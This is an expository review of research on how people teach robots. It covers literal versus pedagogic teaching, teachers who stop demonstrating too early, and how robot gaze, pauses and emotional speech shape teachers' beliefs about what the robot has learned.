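Suppose a teacher takes two red cubes from a box and says she wants things like these. The learner is considering two rules it thinks are equally likely: "red things", which covers eight objects in the box, and "red cubes", which covers two of those eight.

A learner that only checks whether the examples fit a rule can't choose, because two red cubes fit both. It gives "red cubes" a probability of 1/2, and would still do so after twenty red cubes. Another learner assumes that the teacher drew each example at random from the objects her rule covers, putting it back before drawing again. If her rule were "red things", she would draw a cube two times in eight, so both draws would produce cubes only one time in 16. If it were "red cubes", both draws would always produce cubes. Bayes' rule then gives

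P("red cubes" | two cubes) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/16) = 16/17

or about 94%. A teacher who expects this learner can reasonably stop after two cubes. If her robot only checks consistency, she has stopped too early, and it may well bring her a red ball. To rule out "red things", she would have to show it something red that isn't a cube and say that she doesn't want it.

People often assume that a teacher picked her examples to be helpful. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of teaching someone what even numbers are. A random draw from a limited range of even numbers that includes 2, 18 and 202 is as likely to produce {2, 2, 2} as {2, 18, 202}. But a learner whose teacher showed only twos would probably think that "even number" means the number 2. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, describe an earlier experiment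 in which teachers conveyed the size and position of a rectangle by placing two markers on a screen. They nearly always put the markers in opposite corners. A learner who assumes this was deliberate can draw the rectangle exactly, while one who only looks for a rectangle consistent with the markers can't rule out a larger one.

These assumptions can also mislead a learner. If the teacher wants all the red things and picks up two cubes without thinking, the learner that assumes random draws becomes 94% sure of the wrong rule. The learner that only checks consistency stays undecided and can still learn from the next example.

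### Doing a task and showing it

The same difference arises when a teacher demonstrates an action. Researchers call teachers and learners *literal* or *pedagogic*, depending on what each takes the other to be doing. A literal teacher just does the task well, and a literal learner assumes this and infers what she wants from her actions. A pedagogic teacher chooses her actions so that a literal learner will infer correctly what she wants, and a pedagogic learner assumes that she is doing this.

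Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and tries to learn whether it may also walk on the grass by watching which route a person takes. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route. A pedagogic person takes the grass, because only that shows the robot that the grass is allowed.

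Ho and colleagues' model expresses this in three formulas:

P_doing(a | s, R) ∝ exp( Q*(s, a) / λ )

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) × P(R)

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

R is one possible set of rewards, such as "the grass is allowed". Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s under those rewards, and j is a whole route. The formula for doing describes a literal teacher, who usually takes the most valuable action but makes more mistakes as λ increases. The formula for observing describes a literal learner, who applies Bayes' rule to the route it saw. The formula for showing describes a pedagogic teacher, who prefers routes that would lead the literal learner to infer the correct rewards. This preference gets stronger as α increases.

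Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. A literal person takes the pavement half the time if the grass is allowed and always if it is forbidden. A literal robot that sees someone on the pavement therefore gives "forbidden" a probability of 1 / (1 + ½), or 2/3. If it sees someone on the grass, it knows the grass is allowed. A pedagogic teacher who wants to convey "allowed" compares the probability the robot would give "allowed" after each route, which is 1 for the grass and 1/3 for the pavement. With α at 1, she takes the grass three times out of four, and with a very large α, she almost always does.

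Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave like this in two online experiments with 60 participants each. In one, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half of them earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The other half showed a partner which goal was correct, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. Some routes make the goal clear sooner than others. For example, a person who walks along the bottom and then turns up toward a goal on the right-hand side seems at first to be heading for the bottom corner. In the trials where the route mattered, participants who were showing a partner the goal chose the more revealing route 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 times for those who were only trying to reach it.

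In the other experiment, participants crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each color was either safe or lost them two points per tile, and participants knew which. Those who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who knew that another person would learn from their route went out of their way to step on safe colors. They made an average of 1.38 returns to tiles they had already visited, compared with 0.10 for the others. They seem to have walked back and forth to show that a color was safe.

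Steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, so these detours didn't lower anyone's score, and the two groups won about the same number of points. People might be less willing to take detours if they had to guide a heavy robot arm along each one.

Ho and colleagues also gave the routes to a standard program that infers rewards from demonstrations and assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task. The program learned the colors better from people who were showing than from people who were just doing the task, so a learner can benefit from teaching that it isn't designed to recognize.

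All these participants thought they were teaching a person. They might leave out these detours if they were teaching a robot, much as Herberg and colleagues' participants left out pointing for a computer.

### Which wrong assumption costs more

A robot's designers have to decide whether it should interpret people literally or pedagogically, usually without knowing how its teachers will behave. The grass example shows what happens when they get this wrong. Assume that a pedagogic person always takes the grass when it is allowed, and that the pedagogic robot knows this, so it takes a walk on the pavement as proof that the grass is forbidden. Each robot's error is the square of the gap between the probability it gives to "forbidden" and the truth, which is 1 or 0. If the grass is allowed half the time, the average errors are:

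| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Pedagogic person | 0.06 | 0 |

A pedagogic robot, which assumes that people choose their examples to teach it, makes the worst mistakes when the person is literal and is just doing the task. A literal person often takes the pavement for no particular reason, but the robot treats the choice as deliberate and becomes certain of something false. When a literal robot learns from a pedagogic person, it only draws a weaker conclusion than it could have.

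Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff, U:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The proof has three steps. First, with a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it responds in the best possible way to that kind of person. Second, with a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because she is trying to teach that robot. Third, with a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because it responds in the best possible way to a literal person. The proof holds for any kind of human irrationality, as long as trying to teach doesn't make people worse at teaching.

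Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal robot may be the safer choice. The proof alone doesn't establish this, because the two mismatched pairs differ in the person as well as the robot, and a designer can't choose the person. In the grass example, replacing a literal robot with a pedagogic one reduces the error by about 0.06 for each pedagogic person and increases it by about 0.08 for each literal one. The pedagogic robot is therefore better if more than 60% of people are pedagogic. Other tasks would have a different threshold, so the choice of robot depends on how people behave.

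Milli and Dragan gave the colored-tile routes from Ho and colleagues' experiment to two simulated robots, one literal and one pedagogic. Each robot had to guess which of the eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colors was correct. As expected, the literal robot did better than the pedagogic robot on routes from people who were just doing the task. It also did slightly better on routes from people who were trying to teach, even though the pedagogic robot was designed for them, but that difference was not statistically significant.

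One reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so this variation explains only part of the result. Real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

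A more accurate model of people seems the obvious remedy. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the two models predicted the teaching group's behavior much better than either did alone, but the pedagogic robot was no more accurate when it used the mixture. They give a small example of why better predictions may not help. Suppose nine people each want either A or B:

| Demonstration | People who want A | People who want B |
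|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |

A robot wrongly assumes that, among nine people, as many want A as want B. With the correct model, in which a third of each group gives demonstration 2, it considers A and B equally likely when it sees that demonstration. With an incorrect model, in which two thirds of the people who want B give demonstration 2, it leans toward B, which is right for two of the three people who give that demonstration. The other two demonstrations identify the person's wish under either model. The incorrect model raises the probability the robot gives to the correct wishes of all nine people from 12.5% to 14.8%, because the model's error partly makes up for the robot's wrong assumption about how common A and B are.

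*Pedagogical learning* (2017) argues that engineers should expect their data to come from human teachers and build learners that take advantage of this. The tile experiment is a single task with eight possible answers, so it isn't enough to reject the idea, but it does show that people who are trying to be informative aren't informative in the way a standard model predicts. Similarly, in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025), Ham et al. found that people learned recurring patterns in sequences better from examples chosen by human teachers than from examples generated by a model of teaching. They suggest that standard models leave out some of the expectations human teachers have about how learners will interpret examples.

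### Teachers who stop too early

There is little direct evidence of what teachers expect a robot to infer from examples. A good test would be to ask teachers after a lesson which untaught cases they think the robot can now handle, and then have the robot try them. In most studies, researchers instead infer teachers' expectations from the demonstrations they give and when they stop giving them.

Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, developed a way to measure this. Let B be the set of cases that the robot should be able to handle, R the set it can handle after the lesson, and b the set of demonstrations. They define two scores:

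efficacy ε = |R ∩ B| / |B|

efficiency η = ε / |b|

The vertical bars mean the number of members in a set, and R ∩ B is the set of cases in both R and B. If a robot should be able to start from 140 positions and succeeds from 84 of them after six demonstrations, its teacher's efficacy is 60% and her efficiency is 10%.

Sena and Howard call the cases that a robot still can't handle when its teacher thinks she has finished *undemonstrated states*. They take these as a sign that she overestimates the robot. *Ambiguous demonstrations* add little or nothing, usually because they closely resemble earlier ones. They take these as a sign that she underestimates how much the robot has learned from each demonstration. A teacher can make both mistakes, for example by demonstrating one corner of a table five times and never the others.

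In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning guided a small robot arm by hand through a maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone. It could not improve by practicing, so its performance depended entirely on the demonstrations. Without feedback, seven of the 30 participants did reasonably well and most did badly. Participants also gave fewer demonstrations without feedback than when a display showed which starting points worked.

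The teachers' median efficiency was 7.6% without the display and 13.4% with it. Stopping early doesn't by itself lower efficiency, so their demonstrations were probably badly placed as well as too few. Sena and Howard don't mention varying the order of the conditions, so some of the difference may come from practice.

In the second experiment, 36 workers at a horticultural site taught a larger robot arm to pick unhealthy plants out of a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. Each worker had three sessions of up to 15 minutes. The four groups differed in what the robot performed for them during the lesson.

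| What the robot performed | Average efficiency | Undemonstrated states | Ambiguous demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end of the session | 12.8% | 499 | 54 |
| The plant the teacher had just demonstrated | 13.9% | 619 | 51 |
| Any plant the teacher asked for | 15.3% | 485 | 39 |
| The four corners and the center of the tray | 23.5% | 827 | 6 |

The most informative result comes from the workers who could test the robot on any plant. They did hardly better than people who saw nothing, although they could have had the same information as the most efficient group by asking for the four corners and the center. Their extensive knowledge of plants apparently didn't help them. Sena and Howard conclude that novices can't be expected to know how to test for generalization without training.

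The figures for undemonstrated states are harder to interpret. The group that saw the corners and the center left the most states undemonstrated, although it supposedly had the best information. The robot needed about 25 seconds per plant, so five plants after every demonstration took more than two minutes. That allowed at most seven demonstrations in 15 minutes. These teachers may have known that the robot wasn't ready but run out of time. Having few demonstrations also makes them look more efficient, because early demonstrations tend to add more than later ones. It also meant they had fewer chances to give ambiguous ones.

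Even without a time limit, a teacher who stops doesn't necessarily believe that the robot has learned the task. She may be tired, or may think that 80% is good enough. Repeating a demonstration doesn't always mean that she underestimates the robot, either. *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (2021), which summarizes earlier work on adults who train machine learning programs, lists the belief that teaching consistently means showing the same example over and over. Repetition makes sense with a child who is learning to tie a shoe and needs the practice, but a robot that fits a policy to its data may gain almost nothing from an exact copy.

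### Variety that the teacher doesn't think of

Most people seem to know that examples should vary. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020), non-experts taught a program to recognize objects from photographs, and the majority, 77 people, varied their photographs on the first attempt. But only 11 varied them in all four ways that the researchers had drawn from work on how people recognize objects. People may not think to vary something that makes no difference to their own perception, such as the time of day when they photograph a mug.

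*Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) reports that most people who taught a robot dynamic skills without guidance kept changing the direction of the action they provided but not its size. They presumably felt that they were giving the robot a range of examples, but the examples varied only in direction.

An uneven set of demonstrations can be worse than a small one. If 18 of a teacher's 20 demonstrations start with the cup on the left, a program that tries to match the whole set may learn to reach left whatever it sees. To prevent this, the robot in *Shaping Imbalance into Balance* (Hou et al., 2023) guides the interaction during teaching so that the demonstrations come closer to a chosen distribution, such as an equal number from each side. Robots trained on these demonstrations generalized significantly better than robots trained on unguided ones.

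The guidance may also have changed what teachers believed. According to Dallas and colleagues, the robot moved to a new position between trials in one condition and stayed where it was in the other. Teachers whose robot moved thought their demonstrations were more diverse and placed more importance on diversity. The robot learned only after the session in both conditions, so these teachers can't have been reacting to any improvement. Perhaps seeing the robot move reminded them that it would have to work from different places. If so, teachers may know that variety matters but not think of it while demonstrating, which is easier to correct than a false belief.

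Teachers who can see a robot fail tend to demonstrate where it fails, so a teacher who has seen it fail in only one area may demonstrate only there. *Guide Me through the Unexpected* (2025) calls demonstrating where the robot fails a result-oriented strategy. It found that when a display showed where the robot's behavior differed from what was expected, people moved away from this strategy and concentrated on those places instead. In a follow-up simulation, diverse and widespread demonstrations had a significant effect on how well the robot learned.

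### Sensible examples for the wrong learner

Teachers might choose bad examples, or they might choose examples that would be good for a different learner from the one they are teaching. Aboody and colleagues designed an experiment with human learners to distinguish these possibilities.

Researchers told 20 adults how a machine worked. It came with five blocks, A to E, and lit up whenever B and E were both on top of it, whatever else was there. Each teacher then chose three to 20 examples to show someone who knew nothing about the machine. On average, the teachers gave 8.2 examples and rated their confidence that the learner would understand at 6.05 out of 7. Ten learners then saw each teacher's examples and had to predict whether the machine would light up for each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks.

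Half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. The other half judged 70.6% of the combinations correctly. Aboody and colleagues describe this as partial learning because it is well above the 50% that guessing would produce. But these learners may have understood very little, because only eight of the 31 combinations contain both B and E, so a learner who always said "off" would be right 74% of the time.

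Going by their explanations, learners in 42 cases realized that certain blocks activated the machine but named the wrong ones. In another 45, they had a different kind of rule in mind. Some thought the distance between the blocks mattered, and others thought the letters had to spell an English word. The teachers, who knew that only the choice of blocks mattered, had apparently not thought to rule these ideas out.

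Aboody and colleagues then gave the same examples to a simulated learner and varied the set of rules it considered. With 30 simple rules, such as "B and E" or "B or D", the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers were enough for it to assign the right rule a probability of at least 95%. With 120 rules, which included combinations like "B, together with E or C", only five teachers' examples were enough. The examples therefore worked well for a learner that considered few rules. In a second experiment, 200 new learners saw the same examples after learning about two similar machines that also depended only on which blocks were present. They did better than the first group.

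The simulated learner, like a pedagogic robot, assumed that the examples came from a helpful teacher. A version that only checked which rules fit the examples needed one more example on average. With the small set of rules, it gave the right rule a probability of at least 95% for 13 teachers, compared with 15 for the original learner. With the large set, it did so for two teachers, compared with five. Assuming a helpful teacher therefore helped modestly here, although it didn't help in Milli and Dragan's comparison. The size of the set of rules made a much bigger difference than this assumption.

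This should worry anyone who teaches a robot. A person who sees blocks on a machine at least shares most of the teacher's ideas about how machines work. A robot with a camera may pick up on the color of the table, a shadow, or the sleeve of the teacher's sweater, and the teacher has even less reason to rule out these cues than to rule out a rule about English words. But the experiment had no robot learners, so it doesn't show how far teachers misjudge robots.

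People can take into account what a learner knows when they have a way to find out. In two experiments with 312 adults, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (2024) found that teachers chose examples to fit the learner's background knowledge and adjusted them when the learner gave feedback. Aboody and colleagues' teachers got no feedback and could not discover that someone was trying to spell a word.

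### What people conclude from a success rate

Many people will not have taught their robot everything it does. A robot foundation model is a general-purpose program that learns from data on many tasks and can attempt whatever a user asks for, including tasks nobody has tested it on. The user has to guess how well it will do a new task from how well it has done known ones.

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* tested how people predict whether a robot will succeed at a task. Sheidlower and colleagues analyzed the answers of 101 people who judged robots on 16 kitchen tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. Before each task, participants saw some combination of four kinds of information: the robot's estimate of its success rate, its estimate of how it might fail, its actual success rate on a similar task, and a description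 of how it had failed at that similar task. They rated their confidence, then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The chance of seeing a success matched the robot's real success rate.

People interpreted success rates roughly as experts would want them to, and were more confident and comfortable when the rates were higher. Asked afterward, 84% agreed that the success rate on a similar task was useful, and 79% said the same of the estimate for the task itself. But only the estimate significantly improved their predictions, so people may overestimate how much they learn from a robot's record on similar tasks.

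Even with the estimate, their predictions were right only 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who expected success every time would have been right slightly more often. The comparison is a little unfair because Sheidlower and colleagues didn't ask for yes-or-no predictions, and they counted neutral answers about the robot's chances as predictions of failure.

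Participants may also have been overconfident. When they chose "strongly agree", the highest rating of confidence that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. Few people would leave a robot unsupervised around vases if it broke one in four. But "strongly agree" doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so a better test would ask people how many times out of ten they expect the robot to succeed.

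The hardest part of the guess is deciding which tasks are similar. Nineteen participants said that their use of past results depended on how similar the tasks were, and one would ignore the results of a task that wasn't similar enough and "just use my gut." In the study, three members of the laboratory had already matched the tasks by the skills a robot needs for them. A user at home has to match tasks alone, and may go by how similar they seem to a person. Putting a can in the refrigerator and taking one out seem like nearly the same job, but a robot that does one reliably may have learned nothing about the other.

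## What teachers read into a robot's gaze, pauses and emotions

A user who wonders whether a robot can handle a new task can judge by little except its record. During a lesson, a teacher can also watch the robot, as she would watch a person. A child who hesitates before tying the second loop of a shoelace is probably unsure, and one who stares out of the window has probably missed the demonstration. But a robot's eyes move the way somebody designed them to. They may point at a cup because the program is processing the cup, or only because a designer thought people would like the eyes to move that way.

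A visible behavior is an informative cue to a learner's state if it varies with that state. It is misleading if the teacher takes it as a sign of a state it doesn't vary with. For example, Thomaz worked with a robot called Leonardo, which glances at its teacher more often when it performs a task it is unsure of. Suppose it looks up after 80% of the steps it is unsure of and 20% of the steps it is sure of, and that the teacher at first thinks the two are equally likely. A glance then raises the probability that the robot is unsure from 50% to 80%. If it looked up after half of all its steps regardless, a glance would look just as much like a request for help, but the probability would stay at 50%. To tell these two robots apart, a teacher would have to watch many steps and check whether the robot glances more often when it makes mistakes.

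The same cue can be informative about one state and misleading about another, so it matters what the teacher takes it to mean.

### Looking before acting

The teachers in the original Sophie's Kitchen study had to work out what Sophie was doing from its actions alone. In a later version, teachers could also guide Sophie by clicking on an object, which made it choose an action involving that object. For some players, Thomaz added a gaze. Before each action, the program picked out the action with the highest estimated value and any others that came close, and Sophie looked at the object of each one for a second. If the only such action involved the tray, Sophie looked at the tray and acted. If actions involving the tray, the bowl and the flour had about equal values, it looked at all three first.

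The game ran online, and more than 75 people played it. Thomaz compared players who saw the gaze with players who could give the same guidance but didn't see it. She reports what share of their guidance came when Sophie had three or fewer actions to choose from, and what share came when it had three or more. Moments with exactly three choices count in both figures, which makes it possible to work out the separate shares:

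| Actions Sophie was choosing from | Share of guidance with gaze | Share of guidance without gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 52% | 64% |
| Three | 27% | 21% |
| Four or five | 21% | 15% |

Players who saw the gaze gave a larger share of their guidance when Sophie had several actions to choose from. Thomaz concludes that the gaze helped them give guidance when Sophie needed it. The gaze was informative because the number of objects Sophie looked at depended directly on its estimates.

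However, the players may not have needed to interpret Sophie's gaze. Sophie paused for a second per object, so players had five times as long to click when it was choosing among five objects as when it had already settled on one. Without the gaze, the pause was always the same length. A player who ignored the gaze and clicked whenever ready would therefore also have given more guidance when Sophie was uncertain. A third group could have settled this by playing with a Sophie that paused for just as long but stared at the wall.

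Teachers also can't tell from the gaze whether Sophie is confused or indifferent. If it makes no difference whether the flour or the eggs go into the bowl first, a well-trained Sophie may value the two actions about equally and look at both. A teacher who thinks Sophie is confused will give it guidance it doesn't need.

Thomaz tested a larger set of cues on Leonardo, a robot whose face has more than 20 moving parts. People taught it the names of three colored buttons, then asked it to turn them all on. With half of the people, Leonardo looked at the button it thought the person was pointing to, looked back up when it had registered the name, and shrugged when it had not understood. With the other half, it stared straight ahead unless it was about to press or point to a button, and it nodded or shook its head only when asked a direct question.

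| Sessions | Average time with cues | Average time without cues |
|---|---|---|
| All | 105 seconds | 176 seconds |
| At most one error | 90 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Two or more errors | 112 seconds | 293 seconds |

Thomaz analyzed only 18 people, nine in each group, and the overall difference was not quite statistically significant. The difference was significant in sessions with several errors, probably because the gaze helped people catch mistakes early, judging from the recordings. If a person pointed at the blue button and saw Leonardo staring at the red one, she could quickly point at the red one and name that instead. Without the gaze, she couldn't see the mistake until Leonardo pressed the wrong button. People who didn't see the cues asked it to point to a button 6.9 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for those who did. In sessions with few errors, the cues saved no time. People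 who saw them tended to hold their pointing gesture until Leonardo had looked at the button, whereas the others often went through the buttons at normal human speed.

Leonardo's gaze showed people the information they needed, which was the button its vision system had picked out. It also blinked and shifted its posture to seem alive, but these movements had nothing to do with what it was learning. The same people saw both kinds of behavior, so the experiment can't show whether these movements helped, hindered or had no effect.

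### A dog that slows down when it is unsure

Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, used pauses without any gaze. People used reward and punishment to teach a virtual dog to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog's program, a descendant of Loftin and colleagues' SABL, worked out how likely each direction was to be the best next move. It then summarized its uncertainty in one number, the entropy H:

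H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

P(a) is the probability that direction a is the best one, and the sum runs over all the directions. H is zero when the dog is certain and highest when all directions are equally likely. The program converted it into T, the number of seconds the dog took for each step:

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

| The dog's estimate of the best direction | H | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
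| Certain of one | 0 | 0.51 |
| 90% for one, 10% for another | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Two equally likely | 0.69 | 1.81 |
| All four equally likely | 1.39 | 2.00 |

Sixty people recruited online each trained two dogs that set their speed differently. Some dogs always took half a second per step, some always took two seconds, and others varied their speed according to the formula. People gave the variable dogs explicit feedback (reward or punishment) more often when the dogs were moving slowly, which is when they needed it most. The variable dogs learned in less time than the slow ones and in about as many steps. Compared with the fast dogs, they needed fewer steps and about as much time. People were about equally successful at teaching all three kinds.

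Peng and colleagues say they have no evidence for or against the idea that people helped the dog because it looked hesitant. People may also have helped because a slow dog, like Sophie, gives its teacher more time. One participant said that the slower pace was less stressful and left time to decide. An earlier test by Peng and colleagues makes this explanation more convincing, because slower dogs got more explicit feedback even though each dog moved at a constant speed, regardless of its uncertainty. A robot can therefore get help when it needs it by slowing down, whether or not the teacher understands why it slows.

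Peng and colleagues told some participants that the dog's behavior would change with its confidence. More of these participants understood what the changes in speed meant, and they gave more explicit feedback, but their dogs learned about as quickly and as well as the other participants' dogs.

A teacher who pays attention to the dog's speed can still misread it. If the dog is in a long hallway and every possible room lies in the same direction, it will run even if it doesn't know which room to go to. Its speed reflects its certainty about the next step, but a teacher could easily conclude that it has understood the command.

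Among those with a preference, 73% preferred a dog with a constant speed to one with a variable speed, because they found it easier to predict or control. Some of those who preferred the variable dog said it behaved like a real dog and showed them how well it understood the task. People who had correctly interpreted the speed seemed more likely to prefer the variable dog (40%, compared with 22% of those who had not), but the difference was not statistically significant.

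### Showing an interest

A robot can also show its teacher which example to give next. In *Why Robots Should Be Social*, de Greeff and Belpaeme (2015) had people teach a robot with an animated face to sort animals into seven categories, such as mammals and insects. In each of 50 rounds, a touchscreen showed three animals, and the teacher silently chose one and pressed the button for its category. The robot then guessed which animal the teacher had chosen, and the teacher told it whether the guess was right. For half of the 38 people in the analysis, the robot first looked at the animal that would best fill a gap in its knowledge and said something to show interest in it.

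The robot learned better and faster when it gave this cue. Women tended to follow its suggestions, and men seemed less receptive. Only nine women and ten men saw the cue, so this difference needs more evidence.

The robot's gaze was informative about what it needed to learn, but misleading about what it could see. In every round it leaned over the screen and looked at each picture in turn, but its program received no images, only a list of 16 facts about each animal, such as whether it had feathers and how many legs it had. Participants didn't know this, so a teacher might have avoided a blurred photograph to help the robot, even though the blur made no difference to it. The researchers had deliberately created the impression that the robot could see, because computer vision at the time could not extract all of these facts from a picture.

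### Being watched

Unlike Sophie, Leonardo, the virtual dog and the robot with the animals, the humanoid robot in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014) didn't learn from its teachers. The researchers asked 59 adults, nearly all of whom had never dealt with a robot, to sit across a table from it and show it eight everyday actions. They left one person out of the analysis for ignoring the instructions. The movement matters in some of the actions, such as wiping a window with a sponge, while only the final position matters in others, such as hanging up a phone. After each demonstration, the robot performed the action, and the person could then demonstrate it again or move on to the next.

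Each person saw one of three kinds of gaze. The social gaze followed the object during the demonstration, then moved to the person's face before the robot took its turn. The random gaze jumped between five points, including the object and the person's face, and rested on each for a length of time based on recordings of children aged one to two. The static gaze stayed on a point between the person's face and the table.

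| Robot's gaze | Average speed of the object | Average length of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.24 meters per second | 8.98 seconds |
| Random | 0.28 meters per second | 8.89 seconds |
| Static | 0.32 meters per second | 6.74 seconds |

In the first demonstration of each action, before the robot had tried it, people who saw the social gaze moved the object about a quarter more slowly than those who saw the static gaze, and their demonstrations were about a third longer. Both differences were statistically significant, but the social gaze had no significant advantage over the random one. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that a random gaze doesn't signal understanding but still seems to open a channel of communication. People may have slowed down simply because the robot's eyes were moving.

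The groups didn't differ significantly in the amount of pausing or the shape of the movements, so the slower demonstrations may not have been any clearer.

In *Effects of different kinds of robot feedback*, Fischer, Lohan and colleagues (2013) compared a robot that responded to the teacher's social behavior with one that tracked the objects she presented, and found that teachers adjusted their behavior only to the first. This is hard to reconcile with Vollmer and colleagues' results, because the social gaze in that study mostly tracked the object during the demonstration, and the random gaze responded to nothing. One possible explanation is that Vollmer and colleagues compared moving eyes with a fixed stare, which may be strange enough to make people hurry.

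In Vollmer and colleagues' experiment, the robot's gaze was a misleading sign of what it had taken in. A magnetic sensor tracked the object and cameras tracked the person's head and hands, so the robot recorded the demonstration equally well wherever its eyes pointed. A teacher who slowed down to let its eyes follow her was therefore not helping it record the demonstration.

The robot copied the object's path for half of the actions and moved straight to the end point for the other half. When it was going to move straight there, its social gaze left the object after two seconds and shifted to where the object would end up. An observant teacher could in principle have learned to predict from this that the robot would ignore the path she was showing it.

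### Emotional speech

A robot's emotions might affect a lesson differently from its gaze, because they seem to show that it cares how the lesson goes. In Leyzberg, Avrunin and colleagues (2011), *Robots that express emotion elicit better human teaching*, participants demonstrated dances to a robot by following instructions on a screen behind it. The robot appeared to copy each dance and got a score for accuracy, and participants chose whether to demonstrate the dance again. Leyzberg and colleagues had fixed the robot's dancing and scores in advance. Only its spoken reactions to the scores differed. They were emotional and appropriate for one group, often inappropriate for another, and apathetic for the third.

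People who heard the appropriate reactions demonstrated the dances significantly more often and significantly more accurately than the other two groups. Emotional speech alone can't explain this, since the second group also heard emotional reactions, but ones that weren't matched to the score.

The robot's emotional responses reflected its score, but the score didn't depend on the teaching, so a teacher couldn't tell from the robot's disappointment how well she was demonstrating. She might have felt sympathy and wanted to cheer it up, or she might have taken its disappointment as a sign that it understood the task and was trying to learn it. Only the second explanation involves her mental model of the learner, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Either way, a robot that did learn from demonstrations could have benefited from receiving more of them, and more accurate ones.

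Making a robot's face show its actual progress is difficult in practice. Thomaz describes an attempt to have Leonardo's face continuously express its overall state, calculated from its arousal and how positive its mood was. The face always stayed close to its average expression. The designers replaced this with full expressions that lasted two or three seconds, such as surprise when Leonardo began to form a new task and sadness when an attempt failed. The teacher could now see when something had happened, but Leonardo made the same sad face for small and large setbacks.

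### Robots that appear to learn

Dallas and colleagues offer a way to compare what a robot is learning with what its teacher has reason to believe it is learning. A researcher first marks every moment in the lesson when the robot's program changes, and what causes the change. This places the robot on their four-level scale, which runs from no updates to continuous ones. Some robots combine levels, as when a robot may adjust its grip continuously but revise its map only at the end of the day. The researcher then goes through the lesson again from the teacher's side, starting from the first visible sign that the robot has learned something, and places what the teacher sees on the same scale. A gap between the two positions is a mismatch between when the robot learns and when it appears to learn.

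To try out the scale, Dallas and colleagues took the 195 works in the reference list of Baraka and colleagues' paper on human-interactive robot learning. They kept the 20 in which a robot and a person interacted, the robot's learning was part of the interaction, and the person influenced the robot's behavior. None of the 20 robots learned in a purely continuous way. The closest was Vollmer and colleagues' robot, whose gaze made it look as if it was learning throughout the demonstration, although it never updated.

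Dallas and colleagues call this the teacher's illusion of perceived learning. It creates what they describe as a one-sided loop, in which the teacher keeps adapting because of behavioral cues alone while the robot stays the same. They recommend matching a robot's cues to its actual learning unless the designer intends to distort the teacher's mental model.

Their evidence comes from a small sample of existing studies, and only three of these provide evidence for the illusion itself: Vollmer and colleagues' experiment, Nagai and colleagues' session with the stacking cups, and Schrage-Prent and colleagues' exploratory study of dog-training methods. Nagai and colleagues' robot learned nothing either, but its gaze did show what it was attending to.

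The fact that people adapt is also weak evidence that they believed the robot was learning at that moment. Someone may slow down because the robot's eyes are following her hands, which only requires her to believe that it is watching. All of Vollmer and colleagues' participants had heard that the robot would try to reproduce their movements, so those who saw the static gaze also had reason to think it was registering some of what they did.

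Repeated demonstrations are better evidence, because there is little point in showing an action again unless the robot can improve. Vollmer and colleagues found that people demonstrated an action 1.56 times on average if the robot copied the path of the movement, and 2.64 times if it took a straight line instead. The average rose to 2.99 for actions in which the movement mattered and the robot ignored it. After a wrong attempt, people also tended to simplify their second demonstration. Neither repeating nor simplifying could help, because the experimenters had decided in advance how the robot would perform each action. The most informative cue was that the robot made the same mistake every time. People gave up after about three demonstrations, and they may have concluded that the robot couldn't learn, that they had explained the action badly, or just that it was time to move on.

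Experimenters often use robots that don't learn, so that they can show everyone the same performance and vary only the cue. Leyzberg and colleagues' dancing robot is another example. This method can show whether a cue affects people, but it may exaggerate how much the cue would matter in an ordinary lesson. A teacher who can see the robot getting better or worse at the task has less need to guess its progress from its eyes or tone of voice.

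Gietl (2025), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, studied how such visible progress affects teachers. In virtual reality, 24 people taught a humanoid robot to pick up and put down objects. Gietl varied the robot's initial skill and how many demonstrations it needed. People generally had a better opinion of the robot when it learned fast. Their motivation to teach and their confidence in their own teaching depended on whether the robot succeeded, regardless of how fast it learned. Gietl suggests that any progress they could see encouraged them to continue.

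If so, someone teaching a robot that updates only after the session may give up before she sees any benefit. The cleaning robot has a similar problem, because its early progress isn't visible. But Gietl found the link between success and motivation in an exploratory analysis added after the main one, and the link concerns how people felt about teaching, not how well they taught.

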